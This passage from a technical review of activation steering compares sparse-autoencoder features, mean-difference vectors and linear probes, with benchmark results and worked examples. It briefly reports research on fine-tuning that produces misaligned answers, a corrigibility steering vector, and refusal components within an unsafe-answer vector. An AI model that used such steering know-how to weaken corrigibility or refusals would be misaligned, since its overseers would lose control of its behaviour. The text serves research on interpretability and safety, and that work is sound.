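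Adding features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama trained on medical advice, adding a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. In Gemma 2, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced them from 28% to 1%. The Gemma 2 result is a little odd if misalignment is a matter of character, because polite hedging is a habit of style. Adding the feature may restore a whole pattern of careful answering, or the judge may rate hedged answers as less harmful.

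Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the source of the features. The pages that activated them most included stories about villains, accounts of coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on such documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after a model had tidied them up and added matching prompts. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material produced it at rates of up to 10%. The raw pages still increased the targeted feature in 21 of 23 tests, so a feature can increase without changing behaviour in the expected way.

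All of these rates come from eight questions with 30 answers each, which GPT-4o-mini rated. The models have 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger models or other SAEs.

### Personal writing style

Methods for imitating an author's style had trouble separating the style from the author's favourite topics. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (July 2026) proposes using SAEs to separate them, on the theory that style and content fall into different features.

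The method runs Llama 3 8B on a user's past texts, encodes every token's activation with an SAE, and averages the results into one profile. It then decodes the profile into a vector and adds it to the model's activations whenever that user asks for text. A second vector captures habits that depend on the situation. To compute it, the method groups the user's past requests by wording and takes a mean difference for each group, so this step, unlike the first, uses contrasting texts.

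On a headline-writing task, the ROUGE-L score was 0.131 without personalisation, 0.152 with Zhang and colleagues' vector from the earlier section, and 0.164 with the full method. Removing the situational vectors from the full method lowered the score to 0.155, and removing the SAE vector instead lowered it to 0.138. A GPT-5 judge also gave the full method a higher average personalisation score than Zhang and colleagues' vector, 2.09 compared with 1.95.

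It isn't clear that the SAE helps for the stated reason. The decoder is linear, so decoding the average profile gives the same vector as rebuilding every activation and averaging the results:

b + z̄₁d₁ + z̄₂d₂ + … = average of ĥ = (average of h) − (average of e)

Here z̄ is a feature's average activation. The vector is therefore the average of the user's activations minus the SAE's average reconstruction error. The method doesn't select features that represent style or remove features that represent topic. It also doesn't subtract the activations of other texts, so the vector includes whatever all texts have in common.

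The paper also tested plain averaging, which scored only 0.136. If both averages use the same tokens, the gain to 0.155 must come from leaving out what the SAE fails to reconstruct, or from the choice of layer and strength. The first explanation is possible because an SAE may miss rare details of a user's topics more than common habits of style. The paper does report that its SAE-based style features held up better when the user's history changed in topic or length. A more direct test would keep only features with style labels and check whether the gain remains.

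### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

A steering vector is in the same space as a model's activations, so an SAE can break the vector into features. This could show, for example, how much a vector for positivity also represents food. Earlier attempts had mixed results. Conmy and colleagues found that some of a vector's features looked irrelevant to the behaviour, and that removing them sometimes improved steering.

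Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explained why this goes wrong. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to compute a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B and ran it through one of Google's published SAEs for that model. They then did the same with a vector of zeros. The table shows the results for the four features that ranked in the top five for both vectors.

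| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

The encoder computes wᵢ · h + cᵢ. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the dot product is small and the output is mostly the bias cᵢ.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve this, because activations also have default components that are present regardless of the text. Suppose every activation contributes about −90 to feature 4888, and the encoder has learned a bias of +90 to cancel it. The feature then stays near zero on ordinary text. A steering vector is one activation minus another, so the −90 cancels out. The encoder still adds its +90 bias, which makes the feature look strongly active, and multiplying the vector by ten doesn't restore the −90.

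The other problem is that an SAE can't give features negative values. A steering vector for corrigibility should have negative values for features typical of uncorrigible answers. Mayne and colleagues found that, of the features active on prompts with either corrigible or uncorrigible answers, 51% were more active on those with uncorrigible answers. The SAE can only give these features a value of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

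Some of the steering vector's negative components appear in the SAE's decomposition as positive activations of other features. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, so a component of −5 units along feature 14004 gives a projection of +4.1 on feature 3517. The SAE's decomposition of the corrigibility vector then includes feature 3517, although that feature was hardly active on either the positive or the negative prompts.

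Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations from each side of the contrast separately, then subtracting the results. This way, the SAE only has to process normal activations, and the differences can be negative. However, the method introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. They left testing it to later work.

### Training an SAE on the differences

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a new SAE on steering vectors instead of using one made for activations. They collect activations for every token in two sets of texts, such as unsafe and safe answers. They pair each activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second, and the difference between the two is one small steering vector. The new SAE learns to rebuild thousands of these differences from a short list of directions.

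This removes the mismatch, because the SAE doesn't rely on its inputs having the default components or the usual length. Its features still can't be negative, but it can learn a separate direction for "less of this". The decoder has no offset and the data isn't centred, which avoids the problem that centring causes for PCA on contrastive pairs.

They also label each direction by its effect. They steer the model with the direction, and another model compares the steered and unsteered answers and describes the change. This label describes what steering with the direction does, unlike a label based on the texts that activate a feature.

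Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the method to a mean-difference vector for unsafe answers and found that it contained components related to refusing requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The vector may have contained them because the texts included dangerous requests, which the model has learned to refuse.

Like averaging, the method can't separate a concept from a confound that every pair shares. Steering with ordinary SAE features can have side effects too. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias also increased age bias.

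## Sparse-autoencoder features and simple directions compared

A trained SAE provides thousands of directions at once, whereas computing a mean difference requires labelled texts for each concept. *AxBench* compares how well the two kinds of direction detect concepts and steer models, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. SAE features steered worse than mean differences, and prompting steered far better than either.

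### How AxBench scores an answer

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with labels written by language models. The researchers sampled 500 labels for each of four SAEs, two from Gemma 2 2B and two from Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include the concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The other methods used these 144 texts, which cost less than a cent per concept, to find a direction. The SAE method used the feature that the label came from and needed no training texts.

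In the detection test, each method classified new texts by whether they contained the concept. Some of the texts without the concept used related words in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

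overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scores, asked Gemma for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering with a "China" feature, and it recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary mean would be 1, but the overall score is 0 because the harmonic mean approaches 0 as any one score does. This stops a method from scoring well by repeating the concept's name or by ignoring the concept.

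The results are averages over the four SAE layers. For detection, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how far the text contains the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
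| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, from its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

### Reading the results

Mean differences and probes were the best detectors, but the test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. A trained direction could also gain something by picking up on which model wrote a text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote many of those without it. Zhang and colleagues' vectors for personal style had the same problem.

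The SAE's low detection score is partly due to poor labels. Choosing the feature that best separated the training texts, regardless of its label, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector, yet it steered worse than any SAE feature.

An answer with no zero on any of the three scores gets an overall score between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.165 means that between 8% and 17% of the SAE-steered answers had no zero. The range is 12% to 24% for mean differences and 45% to 89% for prompting. Most answers steered with either kind of direction therefore got a zero on at least one score.

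The gap between the two methods also depends on the layer. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the mean difference scored 0.297 and the SAE 0.177. At layer 31 of the larger model, the scores were 0.158 and 0.140, and the mean difference won only 52% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

ReFT-r1 steers the same way as a mean difference, by adding one vector at one layer, but it trains that vector both to detect the concept and to make answers containing it more likely. It scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so adding a single vector can work much better than the results for averages or SAE features suggest. At layer 10 of the 2B model, it came close to prompting, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. In the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07, but ReFT-r1 didn't improve. Larger models may follow instructions well enough to widen prompting's lead over steering further.

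The comparison also avoids two weaknesses of Im and Li's test of PCA. It includes Zou and colleagues' own version of PCA, with texts paired at random, and the researchers scaled the PCA vectors and the mean differences to the same length. The mean difference still steered almost twice as well as PCA.

### Choosing better features

The benchmark paper acknowledges that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words rather than abstract ideas, and that this explains some of the SAEs' poor performance. Later work tried to find features that steer better.

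In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed choosing features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, and found that features rarely score highly on both. A feature chosen because it activates on the right texts will therefore often steer poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the labels, and applied their tag-based method to Gemma 2 9B with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports. For each feature and tag, they combined the share of posts flagged by the feature that have the tag with the share of posts with the tag that the feature flags. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best-matched pairs.

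On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, where it scored around 0.6 for this model. Prompting still did better. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method.

More careful tuning probably explains only a little of this gain. *AxBench* describes choosing the steering strength separately for every method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features. It tried 14 strengths and chose the best using five answers, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature using 15 answers per strength. When they tested 100 random features with the labels Neuronpedia gives them, the scores were close to those in *AxBench*. Clamping doesn't explain the gain, since *AxBench* found it worse than adding the decoder direction (0.088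 against 0.165).

The choice of concepts matters more. The original benchmark fixes a list of concepts and measures how well each method can produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and kept the concepts that best matched them. This is a reasonable way to show that some SAE features steer well, but it is less useful to someone who wants to steer towards a concept that isn't among the 50.

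The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, not the forum tags. The tags are probably easier. "Baseball" is a simpler request than "References to rental services and associated equipment", and prompting also scored higher on the tags. LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't compute mean differences for the tags, so their results don't show that SAE features beat mean differences on the same concepts.

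Easier labels explain only part of the result. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the method does find better features. It may not always work, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a published set of SAEs.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features didn't consistently improve any of the methods it tested. Beyond some number, features with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

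### Topics, formats and tone

Nearly all of this evidence concerns topics. The ten sample concepts printed in *AxBench* include biographical information, C++ syntax, mathematical roots and user interface layout, but no tones or character traits. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels are forum tags, which also name topics.

The scoring also suits topics better than styles, because an answer can bring in a topic with one added sentence, while a warm or formal tone has to run through the whole answer. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with an "alcohol" feature and asked it for the French for "good evening", it answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

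The judge makes mistakes even for topics. With a "cavalry" feature, Gemma changed "The chicken is ready to eat" to "The horse is ready to eat", and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A score of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence of bias.

One of the benchmark's concepts, "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", is closer to style. When steered with the corresponding SAE feature, the 9B model explained natural selection as if it were a successful event, with "attendees" who brought positive energy. When prompted instead, it compared natural selection to a sculptor and kept more of the explanation. The steered answer scored 1.2 and the prompted answer 1.5. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but the feature seems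 to have added content from event reports along with the cheerfulness, much as Konen and colleagues' positivity vector added mentions of food.

Output format is slightly closer to style than topic is. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 9B to follow formatting instructions that were missing from the prompt. Xie chose the features that were most active with the instruction, excluding any that were also among the most active without it.

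| Method | JSON format | All lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Best SAE feature | 43.9% | 92.2% |
| Second SAE feature | 25.6% | 91.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, SAEs match mean differences on instruction following, which is fair for lowercase but not for JSON. The lowercase scores are consistent with a test of 90 answers, which would put the best feature only three answers behind mean differences. For JSON, adding the word "JSON" to the prompt worked 67% of the time, better than any SAE feature. On mathematical reasoning, Xie reports that SAE features did better than mean differences.

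### When a label doesn't match the effect

Xie's results also show that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect in steering. Three features had labels related to JSON, but steering with one of them never produced valid JSON. The two features that made the model write in lowercase had labels about other things, such as audio and punctuation.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported this kind of mismatch in a 2024 case study on using SAE features to reduce social biases. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, they found that the model became less capable outside a certain range of steering strengths. They also found unintended effects, and a disconnect between the contexts that activate a feature and the effects of steering with it. The feature for awareness of gender bias that also increased age bias comes from this study.

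*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines the mismatch in more detail, with examples closer to persona. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers beginning "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature reduced this share to 34% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, although it should have stayed the same or risen if the label described the feature's effect. At 500, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

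However, much of that contemplative text was repetitive. A standard check for loops found no problems, but only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The feature's main effect at this strength may therefore have been to damage the text.

A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label. The model also spoke as "we" in every steered answer, compared with 6% of unsteered ones, a change which its label does not mention. 89% of the steered answers were free of the repetition found in Qwen. However, the test used only three prompts, and a search through the other top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switches like this. A complete change of voice may be rare, even if smaller mismatches between labels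 and effects are common.

### Side effects and whether they can be predicted

Testing features one at a time can also miss side effects that appear when several change together. In the same Qwen model, the researchers subtracted the disclaimer feature along with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder". Subtracting any one of them at that strength left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but subtracting all three sometimes reduced a recipe to an outline with codes in place of details, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

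This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all the prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations about as much. It never happened in 360 answers with five other sets of three features. The size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain this damage. The other sets caused other damage, mostly repetition, so subtracting several features at once is risky in general.

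It would help to know which features will cause trouble before steering with them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models and measured two things:

- **Stability** is how consistently a feature changes the next-token logits across contexts, based on the cosine similarity between each change and the average change.
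- **Collateral spread** is how many features in a later SAE change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

Duan then tried to predict both from statistics that don't require steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often the feature is active alongside them, and how many output tokens it directly affects. The rank correlation between predicted and actual stability was 0.55 in GPT-2 small, 0.59 in Pythia 70M, 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B. This version of stability counts opposite effects against a feature. When Duan ignored the sign, the predictions for Gemma were no better than chance.

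The more practical test compared new features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted not to. In Llama, the predicted-clean features had about a quarter less collateral spread (0.209 against 0.281) but were no more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable but had no clear advantage in collateral spread. They did better on both measures in GPT-2 small, but only slightly better in Gemma, and only on collateral spread. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a developer would have to steer with a few hundred features in each new model to train the predictor before using it on the rest.

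Duan used small pushes at a single token of Wikipedia text, adding each decoder direction at a strength of 1, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at values of at least 100. Duan also measured collateral spread in other SAE features, not in the text a steered model writes. The results therefore don't show whether these statistics can predict a loss of fluency or an unwanted change of tone over a whole answer.

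## Whether the direction that detects a concept also controls it

In *AxBench*, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept and the worst for steering towards it. Researchers had warned for years that a probe's high score may reveal little about the model, because the probe may have learned the task by itself or the model may contain the information without using it.

### Probes that succeed on information the model ignores

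Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

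A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The extra layer barely improved the probe's ability to predict parts of speech, but made it much better at memorising. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

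*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. A control is more useful if it resembles a shortcut the probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

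Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing it. They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and six grammatical properties:

1. Train a linear classifier to read the property from the last layer's activations.
2. Remove the directions the classifier uses.
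3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Check how well BERT still predicts words.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. With no directions removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly in this test, where the words were visible to it. The table shows four of the six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
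|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT did far more damage than removing random directions, which shows that BERT relies on it. The probe could also detect where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship.

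Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important too, but this is less certain. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Their result for phrases is also limited, because BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random removal, so the model may use this information slightly.

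*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), a later study, shows that the effect of changing a model's activations depends on the layer. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater", because "officers" belongs to the relative clause "the officers love". The study changed BERT's activations so that probes would place the verb inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as grammar requires, it should then predict "are". Probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but only changes to the middle layers shifted BERT's predictions toward "are".

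These studies changed every direction their classifiers had found, but steering usually adds a single vector, so researchers have to choose among directions that all detect the concept. Li and colleagues found that mean differences steered LLaMA towards truthful answers better than their probes' directions did. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction on true and false statements and found that their mass-mean probing, a method based on the mean difference, identified directions for truth better than other linear probes did.

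### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

A probe can detect a concept better than the mean difference does and still be a worse steering vector. Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries, which average (1, 0) for texts with the concept and (0, 0) for texts without it. The mean difference is then (1, 0), and the second entry has the same average in both groups.

Within each group, both entries have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For example, both might increase when a text is more emphatic, while only the first also depends on the concept. The covariance matrix Σ has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). If both groups follow normal distributions with this covariance, the direction that separates them best is the Fisher discriminant:

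w = Σ⁻¹ × (mean difference), which is proportional to (1, −0.8)

The probe gives the second entry a negative weight to correct for emphasis. For example, a very emphatic text without the concept might have the activation (1.2, 1.5). The mean difference scores this text 1.2, above the midpoint of 0.5 between the groups, and so misclassifies it. The probe scores it 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0 and classifies it correctly.

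With either direction, the groups' average scores are 1 apart. But the standard deviation of the scores within a group is 1 for the mean difference and only 0.6 for the probe. For normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(distance between averages / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This gives 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.88 for the probe.

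Steering along the probe's direction at a strength of 1 moves an activation from (0, 0) to (1, −0.8). This adds the concept but also makes the text less emphatic, even though texts with the concept are no less emphatic than others. It also moves the two entries in opposite directions, although they normally move together. The negative weight was useful for correcting a measurement, which steering doesn't involve.

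In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between filters and patterns in the analysis of brain recordings. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the sensors, while a pattern describes how the sensors' readings change with the signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a filter can put weight on a source with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise shared with other sources. A linear probe is a filter, whereas a steering vector should be closer to a pattern.

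To turn a filter into a pattern, we multiply it by the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both groups together. If the groups are equally large, this matrix has the rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and the result is

(1.25 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 1 × 0.8) = (0.61, 0)

This points in the same direction as the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the same is true for the Fisher discriminant in general. This is a good reason to expect the mean difference to steer better, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the mean difference still includes any confound that all the pairs share, and the calculation ignores how later layers respond.

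### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether real models behave like this example. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, with TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. Earlier studies had compared only a probe with a mean difference, so they built a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (mean difference), rescaled to length 1

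Here I is the identity matrix. A larger λ makes the correlations between entries matter less, so the direction moves from the discriminant towards the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per entry within the groups. In the two-entry example, τ is 1.

| λ | Direction before rescaling | AUROC | Cosine similarity with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
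| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| τ | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10τ | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

In a real model, the best probe has a nonzero λ. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a covariance matrix with thousands of rows from 1,000 reviews or about 2,900 answers. These were too few to invert the matrix without a nonzero λ.

To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker tested them all at the same level of side effects. They measured side effects as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without and with steering, after 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For one sentence, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering, and it is zero if the probabilities don't change.

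Probing worked best with λ near τ, where the directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the directions were much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at τ changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the best false answer by only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did.

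In a further test at ten layers of each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges of best directions overlapped in four of the 59. The one exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect. This is much more convincing evidence of a gap between probing and steering than results from one chosen layer and strength, but it covers only two concepts in three fairly small models.

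It is less clear whether any direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference when the researchers computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review and steered on prompts made from the first 24 words plus "Overall, the experience was". When they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The effect of the direction at τ also fell, from 76% to 100% of the mean difference's effect to only 22% to 54%.

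For truthfulness, the result depended on the layer and the steering method. When the researchers rotated the activations instead of adding a vector, an intermediate direction had 73% more effect than the mean difference in Llama and 40% more in Qwen. However, the rotation acted more strongly on the test questions than on the Wikipedia sentences used to set its strength, and this difference favoured the intermediate directions.

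The gap was also smaller for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Steering along the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers had varied from one attempt to the next. The probe's direction worked about as well in Qwen and Gemma, and less well in Llama (32 points against 44). So a probe's direction can be a good steering vector, but the probe's AUROC doesn't show whether it will be.

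Probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's, using text unrelated to the concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes, while the transferred mean-difference steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The comparison is only approximate, because AUROC and steering effect are different measures and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than ordinary text. Still, a transferred probe that detects a concept in another model is weak evidence that the matching steering vector will work there.

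For truthfulness and sentiment, the measured effects of steering are only changes in probabilities after fairly weak interventions. The researchers didn't measure whether steering changed the models' answers on TruthfulQA or whether longer texts stayed fluent.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The covariance describes how activations vary before the push. To predict what a push will do, we also need to know how the rest of the model responds. For small pushes, the Jacobian describes this response. It is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each entry of the activation. Each number in the matrix is how fast that token's logit changes as that entry increases.

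Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the activation has two entries:

| Word | Probability | Effect of first entry on logit | Effect of second entry on logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| "good" | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| "the" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the Jacobian J by a steering vector v gives the change in each logit. The vector (1, 0) raises the three logits by 2, 1 and 0. The vector (0, 1) changes none of them, even if a probe can detect the concept perfectly from the activation's second entry.

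Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the Jacobian to explain why a direction that detects a concept may fail to control it. They define how strongly a model expresses a concept as the total probability of a list of tokens. For a small push, the change in this probability is a product of three factors:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here r is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for others, σ is the standard deviation, and corr is the correlation, both weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

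- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the model's predictions at all.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It is low when the model is almost certain to use the concept's words or almost certain not to.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is whether the push favours the concept's words over others. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

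With "great" as the only word on the list and v = (1, 0), the factors are 0.78, 0.40 and 0.83, and their product is 0.26. A push of strength 0.1 should therefore raise the probability of "great" by about 2.6 percentage points, and the exact increase is 2.7. If the context had given "great" a probability of only 0.1%, responsiveness would have been only 0.03 and the same direction would have had hardly any effect.

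Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Capacity was concentrated in few directions, and in a typical context the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 of several thousand directions, depending on the model. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38% more. Much of what a probe uses to detect a concept can therefore lie along directions that barely affect the output.

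To study responsiveness, they looked at which tokens gained probability from steering. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary before steering. This is a loose limit, since Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the top 2.5% contains more than 3,000, including nearly every word that would make sense in the context.

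The alignment results are a bigger problem for steering with a fixed vector. For each context, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would raise the concept's probability most efficiently. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When they used one context's best direction in another context, it kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

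Even within a single prompt, a vector can work much better at one token than at another. Shafran and Geva tested a vector for "green" on the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last token had the highest capacity, but the vector's alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at that word had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of the answer "green" as steering at the last token.

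Shafran and Geva then steered on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely. This may be one reason Tan and colleagues found questions on which steering backfired, although Shafran and Geva didn't test those questions.

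The formula guarantees some of this pattern, because a product of three factors is small whenever one of them is small. The experiment adds evidence that the formula still works for larger pushes and that the factors vary enough in real text to matter. Shafran and Geva defined a concept by listing tokens that appeared in texts with the concept but not in neutral ones. This definition suits a geographic location, but it is a poor fit for styles such as a warm tone or a sarcastic persona.

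They used these findings to build what they call causal probes. They averaged the model's sensitivity over the training texts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained a linear probe that could use only those directions. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes improved the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

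Causal probes are good evidence that part of the gap between detecting and steering comes from directions with little capacity. They are less useful as a steering method, because they often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier to compute. Despite the name "causal", the experiment doesn't show that the model uses their directions.

### A perfect detector that steered the wrong way

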